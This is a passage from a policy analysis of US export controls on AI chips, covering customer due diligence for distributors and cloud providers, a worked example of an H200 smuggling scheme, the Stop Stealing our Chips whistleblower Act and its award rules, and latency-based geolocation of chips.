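BIS expected the policy to bring 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application. That might be enough time to fill in a form, but hardly enough to investigate a Chinese cloud company's customers. BIS does promise to check the certifications routinely, using whatever methods it considers appropriate. The rule also meant that, for most of 2026, an exporter had to document its customer more thoroughly to sell H200s openly to Shanghai than to sell them to a new company in Kuala Lumpur. The sale to Kuala Lumpur needed no licence unless the buyer had a Chinese parent or some other restriction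 applied.

Chip factories have faced a stricter rule since January 2025. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, followed the discovery that TSMC had unknowingly made Huawei's AI chips for another Chinese firm, Sophgo. The rule presumes that an advanced chip is restricted, so a foundry cannot simply ship one to a customer it cannot identify.

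Members of Congress pressed BIS to enforce this rule in the summer of 2026, because the retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule had left its status unclear. In June, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, asked BIS to deal with foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms that order custom chips, according to The Star's *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers* (2026). In July, Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote that the loophole "remains open today". In August, John Moolenaar (2026), the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS to make clear that the rule still applied. In November, BIS largely met their requests with a new rule that kept the presumption and narrowed the ways of overcoming it, as Morrison Foerster explain.

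The same November rule moved distributors slightly closer to the foundries' position. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS wrote in the rule that data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters must "perform robust due diligence on their customers", including on indirect ownership. But the new licence requirement for data centres with Chinese users still depends on what the exporter knows. A version of the foundry rule for distributors would go further by presuming that a large order of AI chips was bound for a barred user until the distributor had documented the actual user.

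### What a full duty would contain

No rule in force requires distributors to take all of the following steps. But parts of them appear in BIS guidance, licence conditions and the contract terms that export lawyers recommend.

| Step | What the check should produce | Who would bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Registration papers, directors, a real address | The reseller that deals with the buyer |
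| Beneficial owner | The people or parent company in control | Buyer declares, reseller verifies |
| Means and premises | Source of funds, staff, building, power, cooling | Reseller, with the distributor's help on large orders |
| End-use statement | A signed account of the chips' purpose and users | Buyer |
| Resale conditions | A promise to repeat the checks and give notice of any resale | Every seller, in its contract with the next |
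| Proof of delivery | Identifiers of the chips installed at the stated address | Reseller and data-centre operator |
| Later checks | Evidence that the chips and the user are still the same | Distributor or BIS |
| Records | The complete file, kept for at least five years | Every seller |
| Reports of suspicion | Details of doubtful orders, including refused ones | Every seller, to BIS |

Ownership is the hardest of these facts to establish. A dealer can buy access to company databases, but the true owner may hold the company through several others in countries that do not publish shareholders' names. The law firm Parker Poe warned in *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) that no commercial screening tool could add up the stakes held by owners on different US restricted lists. It also warned that European privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law might bar companies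 from collecting the ownership data BIS wanted. A workable duty would need to specify what a dealer does when the law prevents a customer from answering. Refusing the sale is the safe choice, though it would shut out some honest buyers.

End-use statements are easy to sign, and a smuggler will sign one as readily as anyone else. Morgan Lewis cautions that a signed statement alone cannot outweigh other signs of a violation. The statement still helps prosecutors later, because it gives them a specific lie to prove.

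Each contract in the resale chain has to repeat the resale conditions, because a distributor usually has no agreement with its reseller's customers. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators and suppliers obtain audit rights, the power to suspend or end a contract, and a promise to cooperate with official end-use checks. A distributor can enforce these terms against a reseller that wants more stock next quarter, but they are much less useful against a front company that plans to buy once and disappear. BIS's power to enforce them also depends on the country where the reseller operates.

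Requiring dealers to report their suspicions would fill a gap in the current guidance, which lets a seller with unresolved doubts refuse an order and tell nobody. The buyer can then try another dealer with a better story. If every dealer reported refusals, as banks report suspicious transactions, BIS could see when the same director approached six dealers in a month. Someone would have to read the reports, and Congress did raise BIS's budget by 23 per cent for fiscal 2026, with several million dollars reserved for semiconductor enforcement. But if dealers could be punished for reporting too little, they would probably file many reports about harmless customers.

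### One order for 2,000 chips

Suppose a company founded three months ago in Arizona wants 2,000 H200 chips for a new data centre. They come in 250 servers and cost $80 million at $40,000 a chip. The company orders from a small reseller in Phoenix, which buys from a larger one in Texas, which buys from a national distributor. Every party is American and the stated use is domestic, so nobody applies for an export licence, BIS doesn't learn of the sale, and the only checks are those the sellers make. Prosecutors alleged in December 2025 that a smuggling network had exploited this kind of sale, using straw purchasers and American warehouses to make chips bound for China look like domestic orders.

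The Phoenix reseller can learn the most because it meets the buyer. It can look up the registration, identify the director and ask who owns the company. It can also check whether the plan is physically possible. By Sastry and colleagues' figure for H100 servers, 2,000 chips need at least 2.5 megawatts before cooling. The company should therefore be able to show a lease and a power contract of at least that size, which the reseller can confirm by calling the landlord and the utility. BIS's advice on extra scrutiny at 10 megawatts would not apply unless the building also housed other large AI clusters.

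A crude front company would probably fail this check, because a company with only a rented mailbox cannot show that it has 2.5 megawatts of power. A new company with no trading history is harder to judge, because many genuine AI start-ups look the same. If the reseller turned away every young company with an outside investor and a large order, it would lose much of its honest business.

Now suppose the Arizona company is a well-prepared front. It has rented 3 megawatts in a real data centre and hired a local director, who declares that she owns the company. The $80 million came from an investment fund in Delaware. The reseller can ask who put money into the fund, but it cannot compel an answer, and the fund's lawyers may reply that its investors are confidential. The source of the money is therefore the first link the reseller cannot trace, and this happens before any chip has moved.

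The Texas reseller knows less about the buyer because its own customer is the Phoenix reseller. The Phoenix reseller has a good commercial reason to withhold the buyer's name, since the Texas firm could otherwise offer the buyer a lower price next time. BIS's red flag on distributors should prompt the Texas firm to ask who will use the servers, but the firm may well accept an assurance that the final customer is an American data centre. A law could avoid this conflict by letting the Phoenix reseller send its file directly to BIS or a registrar. The recipient would tell the Texas firm only that the file was complete.

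The national distributor is two steps from the buyer but can see ordering patterns that the others cannot. If the Texas firm normally buys 40 servers a year and suddenly wants 250, the distributor has reason to ask why. It also knows whether other resellers placed unusual orders that week.

All three sellers approve the order. Technicians install the servers, and all 2,000 chips give correct cryptographic replies from the right address. Three weeks later the company removes 190 of the servers and trucks them to a freight forwarder. Most of the chips are now gone, though every document in the sellers' files was accurate when they collected it. The sellers have no ordinary reason to return to the building. They may hear of the chips again if someone asks them for repairs or upgrades, though a careful smuggler would have the servers repaired elsewhere. BIS lists a service request for an item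 with an uncertain licence history as a red flag.

Checks at the point of sale therefore establish only that a plausible buyer, with room and power for the chips, existed on the day of the sale. They don't show whether the buyer will resell the chips the following month or what the chips are computing. They do make fraud more expensive, since the front in this example had to rent real space and employ a real person. Some alleged smugglers have spent much less. Morrison Foerster describes a Florida company called Janford Realtor, which had no legitimate role in the chip industry, and a California company founded 20 days after the relevant controls began.

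The Arizona company could get past even careful dealers by splitting its order. If it ordered 1,000 chips from each of two unconnected dealers, it could rent only 1.25 megawatts and show both the same room. Each dealer would correctly find enough power for its half of the order, but the company would end up with 1,000 chips it could not run. Neither dealer could discover the other's sale without a shared record, so customer checks work much better alongside a chip registry.

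### Customers who rent

A company that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them, in which case no distributor has a buyer to check. American export law allowed this for years. BIS advised in 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations and repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

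The November 2026 rule keeps part of that position, because it restricts the supply of chips to a data centre and not the rental itself. An exporter selling to a data centre in Norway now has to consider who rents there, which means relying on the data centre to check its own customers. BIS had moved in this direction in May 2025, when it listed as a red flag a cloud provider that could not affirm that its users were headquartered outside China. According to Morrison Foerster, the new control also covers later changes of use, even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale.

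A cloud provider would begin with the same checks as a chip dealer: the customer's identity, its beneficial owner, the source of payment and a declared purpose. It would repeat them when a customer asked for much more capacity, and treat accounts that appeared to belong to one group as one customer. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster recommend screening customers by internet address and location and keeping logs of who used the machines, when and from where. Internet addresses are easy to disguise, so the payment and ownership records probably matter more.

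Cloud providers have a large advantage over dealers because their relationship with the customer continues, so they can end the customer's access within minutes. A dealer that discovers the truth about a customer a month after delivery can do little except tell BIS.

Front companies can rent chips as well as buy them, and they can sublet what they rent. A provider's records on a Singaporean start-up may therefore be in order even though the start-up's only client is a laboratory in Beijing. Chinese companies could also spread their rentals to stay under the November rule's threshold, which works out at more than 570 H200s. A company could rent 500 H200s in each of four unconnected data centres, provided none of the four had other large Chinese customers. It would struggle to train one model across the four sites, but using the 2,000 chips to run finished models for users would be much easier.

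The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act to give BIS authority over a foreign person's use of controlled items through the internet or a cloud service when that use poses a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, under an expedited procedure (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Two Republicans and two Democrats had introduced a Senate version in December 2025 (U.S. Senate, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the law firm Latham & Watkins described it as awaiting action there. It had not become law by 25 June, when the advocacy group FDD Action published its endorsement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

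The November rule uses existing powers to do some of what the bill is meant to do, which may make the bill seem less urgent. But the rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it appears to leave out a data centre in Virginia that buys its chips from an American dealer and rents them to a Chinese company. The bill would let BIS regulate that rental directly, though BIS would still have to write the rules requiring providers to check their customers.

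A weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (IANS, 2026) reports that Moolenaar and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer introduced it in June 2026. The bill might help a provider that wants to cooperate but worries about breaching its customers' confidence, though it would do little about a provider that prefers not to know about misuse.

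### The cost of checking and the reward for not looking

The cost of a customer check depends much more on the buyer than on the size of the order. Suppose a proper check, with an ownership search and a site visit, costs $5,000, and a reseller keeps 5 per cent of each sale. On the $80 million Arizona order, the reseller earns $4 million and the cost of the check is negligible. On a single eight-chip server at $320,000, it earns $16,000 and the check takes almost a third. Large distributors already employ compliance staff, so a uniform duty would tend to push small dealers out of the business. BIS would then have fewer firms to supervise, but universities and small companies might pay more for their servers.

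Lawmakers could exempt small orders, as Fist and Grunewald proposed for inspections, but smugglers might then split their purchases to qualify. They could also let dealers share the work. If an approved auditor had verified a data centre in March, a second dealer could rely on the result in May after confirming that nothing had changed and that the first order had not already used the available power. Honest buyers would no longer have to assemble the same papers for every supplier, but a customer approved by mistake could buy from any dealer that relied on the approval.

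A bigger difficulty is that the seller earns money by saying yes. Take a reseller with some doubts about the Arizona order. If the buyer is honest, looking closely costs only the price of the check. If the buyer is a smuggler, looking closely costs the reseller its $4 million profit. Suppose that investigators uncover one diversion in ten, that they can prove the reseller's knowledge in one of every five cases they uncover, and that the fine is twice the value of the order, or $160 million. The expected fine for selling to a smuggler is then

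0.1 × 0.2 × $160 million = $3.2 million,

which is less than the profit. A reseller that cared only about money would rather not look.

Under a duty to check, investigators would need to show only that the reseller had skipped the check. If they could always show this in the cases they uncovered, the expected fine would rise to 0.1 × $160 million, or $16 million, and checking would be the reseller's better choice. These numbers are invented, but under a knowledge standard, resellers benefit from ignorance whenever knowledge is hard to prove. BIS's warning against self-blinding helps only if investigators can distinguish a dealer who avoided the truth from one who never asked.

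A duty to check customers would also protect careful dealers from losing orders to careless ones, since every dealer would have to ask the same questions. But it would encourage dealers to keep complete files more than accurate ones. A dealer could collect the lease, the passport and the signed statement, notice that the customer's director didn't seem to know what an H200 chip was, and leave that out of the file. Lawmakers should keep the knowledge standard alongside the new duty, so that a dealer who has good paperwork but an obvious reason for suspicion is still liable.

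Fines also deter a reseller only up to the amount it can pay. A dealer with $3 million in assets can lose no more than that, so a one-in-ten chance of ruin is an expected loss of $300,000, far below the profit on the Arizona order. Criminal charges against its owners would be a stronger deterrent, since individuals who break export law can go to prison. Lawmakers could also make distributors share liability for the resellers they supply. A distributor has more to lose and can cut off a reseller's stock, and shared liability would give it a reason to refuse large orders from resellers that won't identify their buyers.

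## The case for paying whistleblowers

In the Arizona example, all three sellers had accurate files, yet 190 servers left the building three weeks later. Several people knew: the technicians who unbolted the servers, the guard who watched the truck leave, the clerk at the freight forwarder who wrote new shipping papers and the accountant who booked the payment. None of them has a duty to tell BIS, but a whistleblower programme would give them a reason to by paying them a share of the fine.

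### What insiders know

Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, argues that many potential whistleblowers are well placed to spot violations that neither BIS nor the exporter can see. They work for exporters, server makers and distributors, and for resellers and data centres in the countries through which smugglers route chips. When Grunewald wrote, BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, while local employees, such as warehouse workers in Kuala Lumpur, were already there.

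Insiders can also help to prove what a seller knew. Exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and Grunewald reports that BIS is reluctant to impose even civil penalties without evidence of knowledge. A salesperson may have the email in which the manager said not to ask where the servers were going. In the earlier sums on the Arizona order, the expected fine was $3.2 million, less than the reseller's $4 million profit. If insiders' evidence raised the chance of proving knowledge from one in five to one in two and nothing else changed, the expected fine would be

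0.1 × 0.5 × $160 million = $8 million,

or twice the profit, even if tips uncovered no extra diversions. A reseller with few assets would still be hard to deter.

Rewards may also make large schemes riskier, because more people know about them. In an invented example, twelve people know of a diversion and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. If a reward doubles each person's chance to 10 per cent, the figure rises to 72 per cent. Smugglers would probably respond by telling fewer people or paying them more to keep quiet, and either would make the business harder to run.

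There is some evidence that people will come forward. *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald was a researcher, cites a case from early 2025 in which Singapore's authorities acted on an anonymous tip and arrested three people over AI servers worth $390 million. But the tip may not have come from an insider, and it came without any dedicated American reward for reporting export violations. The case for paying depends on how many people stayed silent but would have come forward for money, and nobody knows that number.

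Rewards cannot help if the people involved don't know that anything is wrong. TSMC's engineers may not have known they were working for Huawei, which obtained more than 2.9 million AI chip dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of a processor) through front companies, according to IAPS. TechInsights, an independent research firm, discovered the connection when it took a Huawei chip apart and found signs of TSMC's manufacturing. Staff at the front companies probably knew more, so a reward would have to tempt them to report it.

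### The Act that the Senate passed

The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would reward whistleblowers who report violations of any US export control under the 2018 law, although its sponsors had AI chips chiefly in mind. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the bill in April 2025, and the Senate passed it on 20 May 2026. The two sponsors modelled it on the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The Commerce Department would have 120 days after enactment to set up the programme and a secure website for reports.

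Individuals can qualify even if they are not US citizens, which IAPS considers important because most export violations happen abroad. The Act excludes federal employees acting within their duties and individuals on any of three US restricted lists, including the Entity List. A Huawei engineer could apparently still qualify, because the list names the company and not its staff. Companies do not qualify, so TechInsights would have earned nothing for its discovery, though its analysts might have applied in their own names.

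The Act pays only for "original information". The information must come from the informant's own knowledge or analysis, and Commerce must not already have it from another source. It also cannot come exclusively from news reports, court hearings or government investigations, unless the informant was their source. The informant must volunteer it before any official asks.

Informants may report anonymously, through a lawyer if they wish, but Commerce can insist on a name before it pays. Anyone who wants an award must also submit the information under penalty of perjury. Commerce then has 60 days to decide whether a report is credible, and if it is, must open a formal investigation. The department must update the informant within 90 days of the report and at least every 90 days after that. These updates may contain very little, since officials can leave out anything that might compromise an investigation,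 including whether one exists. The only deadline for the investigation is "a reasonable amount of time".

Some people whose job is to find violations cannot normally collect. The exclusion covers directors and officers of an entity that handles a company's internal processes for legal violations, employees of an entity that conducts its compliance or internal audits, and some employees of public accounting firms. The wording clearly covers an outside audit firm, but leaves some doubt about a compliance officer on the company's own staff. The exclusion falls away in three situations:

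- The informant reasonably believed that reporting was necessary to stop conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm".
- The informant reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation.
- At least 120 days have passed since the informant told a supervisor, the audit committee, or the chief legal or compliance officer.

These exceptions suit accounting fraud better than smuggling. A compliance auditor who learns on Monday that 190 servers will leave for China on Friday cannot wait 120 days. The danger is mainly to national security, so the auditor's lawyer would have to argue that the export would also cause financial harm, perhaps through a large fine on the company. Congress could add an exception for imminent illegal exports.

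An employer may not dismiss, demote, threaten or harass a whistleblower for reporting. A whistleblower who suffers retaliation has several years to sue in federal court for reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and legal costs. Commerce must keep the whistleblower's identity confidential until the law requires disclosing it to a defendant in a public proceeding, but may share it with other agencies and foreign police. Whether these protections would help an employee in Malaysia depends on enforcement abroad.

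The Act is not yet law. The last step Congress Docket lists is from 21 May 2026, when the House of Representatives received the Act and held it at the desk, keeping it available for a vote without sending it to a committee. A month earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its own version by 43 votes to 1, according to *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a page on the legislation tracker WTFVote. That margin suggests that opposition is not the main obstacle.

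Other export-control measures have a quicker route into law through the annual defence bill. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report of 9 December, names three in the negotiated text: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The whistleblower Act is not among them, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

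### How much an informant could earn

A whistleblower's award depends on the fine. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 set the maximum civil penalty at $300,000, a figure that rises with inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A criminal conviction can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

An informant would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fine the government collects. On an illegal sale worth $100 million, BIS could impose a civil penalty of up to $200 million. If the seller paid the full $200 million, the award would be $20 million to $60 million. If BIS collected only $2 million, the award would be $200,000 to $600,000.

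| Illegal sale | Largest civil penalty | Amount collected | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million, seller pays in full | $200 million | $200 million | $20 million to $60 million |
| $100 million, seller has little money | $200 million | $2 million | $200,000 to $600,000 |
| $80 million Arizona order, reseller has $3 million | $160 million | $3 million | $300,000 to $900,000 |
| One server for $320,000, seller pays in full | $640,000 | $640,000 | $64,000 to $192,000 |

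The last case would earn no award under some descriptions of the bill. IAPS's brief, which predates the Senate's vote, describes awards only for penalties above $1 million, but the text the U.S. Senate passed sets no minimum. Removing the threshold makes the programme more useful against small resellers, whose fines may never reach $1 million, but it also gives BIS more claims to process.

The percentages limit the total award for each fine, so several informants would have to share it, and people who report jointly receive equal parts. Commerce sets the award within the range by weighing how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. Under the SEC's programme, for example, three informants shared $83 million in 2018, which was 20 per cent of the $415 million that the investment firm Merrill Lynch paid in 2016 for misusing customers' funds.

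Advocates tend to illustrate the bill with the largest possible cases. IAPS suggests that reporting the Huawei violation could have earned $300 million, which assumes a $1 billion fine on TSMC and the maximum award of 30 per cent. BIS's past penalties are much smaller. Grunewald calculates that American civil and criminal export penalties totalled $13 million in the median year since 1996, adjusted for inflation. Thirty per cent of all the penalties in such a year would be $3.9 million. IAPS's median for the years since 2011 is higher, at $29 million, and penalties in a few years have far exceeded either figure.

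An accountant at a small reseller might therefore reasonably hope for $600,000 rather than $60 million. If the accountant sees a one-in-ten chance of getting it, the expected reward is $60,000, which may be less than a year's salary, and any payment may take years to arrive. Under the Act, Commerce "may" pay an award, whereas the SEC must pay an informant who meets its conditions. The 10 per cent minimum applies only if Commerce decides to pay, and an informant who gets nothing has no appeal under the Act.

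### Seized chips and the programme's budget

The Act treats forfeiture inconsistently. Forfeiture means that the government permanently takes property connected with a violation, such as a shipment of servers stopped at a port. The Act describes the programme as rewarding information that leads to a fine or forfeiture, but its payment provisions cover only information that leads to a fine, and they calculate the award from the fine alone.

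Whistleblower rewards are calculated from fines and exclude forfeited property, so a tip that stops a shipment can earn nothing. A clerk at a Los Angeles freight forwarder might warn BIS that servers worth $50 million will leave on Thursday. Agents seize the servers on Wednesday and the government keeps them. If the exporter is an established company, BIS can also fine it for attempting an illegal export, and the clerk can collect a share. If the exporter is a shell company that owned nothing but the servers, there is no fine to collect and the clerk gets nothing. Yet the tip kept $50 million of chips out of China, which is worth more to the government than a fine after they have arrived. Congress could fix the problem by adding forfeited property to the calculation. A share of 10 to 30 per cent of the servers' value would pay the clerk between $5 million and $15 million.

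A separate weakness is that BIS needs staff to read reports and a website to receive them before any whistleblower case has produced a fine to fund them. Grunewald responded in 2025 by pointing out that BIS already collects enough in penalties every year for the programme to establish itself within one or two years. IAPS makes a similar argument in its brief and expects the programme to need no new appropriations.

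That answer does not work for the text the Senate passed, because the Export Compliance Accountability Fund it creates receives only fines from cases that depend on a whistleblower's information or began because of it. BIS's ordinary penalties, on which Grunewald relied, would continue to go elsewhere. Until the first whistleblower fine arrives, the Act requires Commerce to cover the costs from money already available to BIS.

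The programme can therefore start, but at the expense of BIS's other work. The bureau's budget was $191 million in fiscal 2025, according to IAPS, and rose to about $235 million in fiscal 2026. If the programme cost $5 million a year to run and the first fine took three years, BIS would have to spend $15 million that might otherwise pay for inspectors. This is manageable, but it would tempt the bureau to staff the programme lightly in the years when informants are deciding whether to trust it.

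Later funding could also be uneven. At the end of each year, any money the fund does not need for that year's expenses or for outstanding awards goes to the Treasury, so a surplus cannot cover a later shortfall. The duty to cover start-up costs ends after the first deposit, however small. If one fine of $50,000 arrived in 2028 and none in 2029, the programme would again depend on what BIS chose to spare.

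The whistleblower fund might not receive criminal fines, because it takes money only from actions brought by the Secretary of Commerce, and the Justice Department brings criminal cases. IAPS noticed this problem in an earlier version of the bill. By law, criminal fines go to a fund for crime victims, with some exceptions. The Senate's text adds the whistleblower fund to those exceptions but also bars it from taking money due to the victims' fund. An informant whose tip led to a criminal fine could still claim an award, but if the whistleblower fund didn't receive that fine, it would have to pay the award from fines in other people's cases.

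BIS might also have a financial motive to punish companies unfairly. IAPS warned of this and recommended limiting the fund to awards and the programme's core work. The Senate kept a broader use, allowing Commerce to spend the money on any enforcement of the export rules once it has paid all outstanding awards. The year-end transfer weakens the motive because it prevents BIS from building up a reserve, but a bureau short of inspectors would still benefit from a large fine received well before the transfer.

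### Objections from companies

Companies worry that employees will make false or exaggerated reports in the hope of a large payment. To discourage this, the Act allows Commerce to ban people who repeatedly make reports that are not credible, removes protection against retaliation from anyone who knowingly makes a false report, and applies the perjury rule to anyone who wants to be paid. These measures have little effect on an anonymous informant who wants to harm a rival and does not care about the award. An honest dealer then depends on BIS to check the report before acting on it, as Grunewald expects it to.

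Even honest reports take time to review. If 1,000 arrived in a year and each took two working days to assess, BIS would need about nine full-time staff to meet the 60-day deadline, before investigating anything. Overworked staff might meet it by finding fewer reports credible. IAPS replies that informants would supply better leads as well as more of them, with documents and context that save investigators time. This is plausible when an accountant attaches invoices, but much less so when an anonymous message only names a company.

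BIS also has to pursue the cases it opens. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises a New York Times report about an investigation of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. According to the report, which is based largely on unnamed officials, NVIDIA's general counsel contacted Commerce investigators during the inquiry. The case later moved to the Justice Department. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", and no charges are public. An informant who read the report might still wonder whether BIS would pursue a tip about an important customer of a powerful company.

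Another objection is that rewards could tempt people to stage violations. Grunewald answers that conspirators would lose money by reporting themselves. If they paid a $10 million fine, their accomplice would get back at most $3 million. Using a penniless shell company would not help, because the award is a share of what BIS collects. The scheme could be profitable only if someone else bore the fine, such as when a salesperson arranges an illegal order and then reports the employer. Grunewald knows of no such case in other successful programmes.

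The Act should guard against this better. It bars awards for information obtained by breaking criminal law, which would probably exclude the salesperson. But the three exceptions written for compliance staff also apply to this bar, so the salesperson could tell a supervisor, wait 120 days and then ask for an award. IAPS raised the problem before the Senate voted and suggested limiting the exceptions to compliance staff, but the passed text did not do so. Commerce could still refuse to pay, and the salesperson would risk prosecution, so the flaw is more likely to cause litigation than many staged violations.

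Congress should be careful not to exclude too many people when it closes the gap. Minor participants in smuggling often know the most about it, so a rule that barred anyone who had loaded a crate or signed a false form would remove many of the best witnesses.

The objection about internal reporting is more serious. Employees who hope for a reward may go to BIS without telling their manager. A company that hears about a suspicious order from its own staff can stop it the same day, whereas BIS has 60 days to assess a report. Grunewald and IAPS reply that the SEC's programme rewards people who first raise concerns inside their company, and can pay them even if the company then reports itself. According to IAPS, three-quarters of the SEC's whistleblowers in fiscal 2021 had tried internal channels first.

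The Senate's text leaves out both of those incentives. Early internal reporting is not among the factors that determine an award, and it may even make an employee lose one. If an employee warns the company on Monday and the company tells BIS on Wednesday, Commerce already has the information when the employee writes on Friday, so the employee's report may no longer count as original.

An employee who reports only to a manager may also lack protection from dismissal. The Act forbids retaliation against a "whistleblower" for reporting to an employer, but it defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Secretary of Commerce. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the law behind the SEC's programme, which has a similar definition, did not protect an employee who had reported only internally. If courts read the Act the same way, a worried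 employee would be safest writing to BIS before speaking to anyone at work. Congress could remove this incentive by protecting employees who report internally and treating their information as original for a few months after they first raise it.

### Lawsuits and existing rewards

Congress could instead let informants bring *qui tam* suits, in which a private person sues violators on the government's behalf and keeps part of the money. The False Claims Act of 1863 allows such suits over fraud against the government. According to Grunewald, they accounted for about 90 per cent of the $2.2 billion recovered under that law in 2022. Smuggling chips does not usually take money from the government, so Congress would need to authorise these suits for export violations.

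The main advantage of a private suit is that it could go ahead even if BIS was slow or reluctant to act. An informant with strong documents could find a lawyer willing to work for a share of the proceeds and take the case to court. But lawsuits make it harder for informants to stay anonymous, and a suit filed at the wrong moment might warn smugglers whom BIS was watching. Companies would also have to defend themselves against weak cases that BIS would have dropped.

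*Qui tam* suits may also be unconstitutional, as a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024. When Grunewald wrote in June 2025, the government was asking an appeals court to overturn that ruling. Grunewald suggests that private suits could exist alongside an SEC-style programme. The SEC-style programme is the safer starting point because it does not depend on whether the courts uphold *qui tam* suits.

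Some people who report chip smuggling can already claim a reward from the Treasury. Its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) has a programme, created by Congress in 2020 and expanded in 2022, for reports of money laundering and sanctions violations. BIS has encouraged people to report export violations to FinCEN. According to IAPS, the programme also covers some related activities, possibly including export violations, but it pays only if the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action. A civil penalty from BIS alone does not qualify.

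The limits of the Treasury programme matter for ordinary chip sales. A Phoenix reseller might knowingly ship servers to a Chinese-owned company that is under no financial sanctions and pays by normal bank transfer. If BIS fines the reseller $5 million and no other department acts, the employee who reported the sale would get nothing from FinCEN, but could receive between $500,000 and $1.5 million under the Stop Stealing our Chips Act.

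The Justice Department's Criminal Division also has a pilot programme, begun in August 2024, that pays informants from property forfeited in certain corporate crime cases. In May 2025 the department added sanctions offences and customs fraud to its list of subjects, but did not list export-control violations separately. The pilot could still cover a smuggling case that also involved a listed crime. Because it pays from forfeited property, it might sometimes reward the Los Angeles clerk who would get nothing under the Senate's Act.

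### What BIS can learn from a tip

A tip can supply any of the four facts on which US law now depends, and tips are especially valuable for learning what a chip is used for. If the Chinese retailer in the first section started training a language model on its rented servers, its engineers would know, but no record would show it. Insiders could also help reveal dangerous AI development if a law made that reportable.

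BIS still has to test what the informant says. A technician who reports that 190 servers left the Arizona building could attach photographs of their labels. With a chip registry, BIS could confirm within minutes that the servers should still be there and ask the owner to produce them. Without one, it would have to trace the serial numbers from NVIDIA through three dealers. The sellers' customer checks would also give BIS the director's name and the signed statement about what the chips were for. Each claim BIS confirms makes the rest of the report more believable, including claims about who gave the orders, which may not be recorded anywhere.

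The absence of tips tells BIS much less than a tip does. Take a data centre that BIS thinks has a 20 per cent chance of diverting chips. If it is diverting them, assume there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody reports it within a year. If it is honest, assume there is a 1 per cent chance of a false report. After a report, the probability of diversion is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 71 per cent.

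After a year with no report, it is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.99) = 18.5 per cent,

hardly lower than at the start. Silence would mean more if insiders nearly always reported what they saw, but BIS has no way of measuring how often they do.

Random inspections have less of this problem because inspectors choose which chips to check and know how many they have checked. Informants decide for themselves whether to report, so if BIS received 40 tips from Singapore and none from Thailand, smugglers might be avoiding Thailand, or Thai warehouse workers might never have heard of the reward.

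## The case for tracking the hardware and the case against new rules

Registries, customer checks and rewards all rely on people to give BIS accurate information. Supporters of hardware tracking think this is too easy to exploit, because a smuggler can cheaply forge a record or sign a false statement. They want each chip to supply evidence of its location. Much of the chip industry worries that new duties would raise honest companies' costs and drive away their customers, while smugglers evaded them.

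### How a timed signal locates a chip

Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to" (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A satellite tracker would work badly inside a data centre, and a smuggler could remove it. Most proposals therefore estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a message.

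A trusted computer at a known address, which engineers call a landmark server, sends the chip a random number to sign, as in the identity check described earlier, and times the reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal can travel faster. Since the message has to go out and come back, a reply within *t* milliseconds puts the chip within about

150*t* kilometres

of the server.

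Suppose a registry lists a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 kilometres from a landmark server in Singapore. If the chip answers the server's query in 6 milliseconds, it is within 900 kilometres of Singapore. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. The owner cannot cheat by relaying the query to a smuggled chip in Shenzhen, because the detour takes time. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer.

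A reply takes longer than light would need in empty space, because signals in glass fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs a moment to sign. If a busy network stretches the Kuala Lumpur reply to 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,500 kilometres of the server, a circle that includes Shanghai. To reduce the effect of such delays, the server would repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply. Using several servers would narrow the area further, since the chip must lie inside every server's circle.

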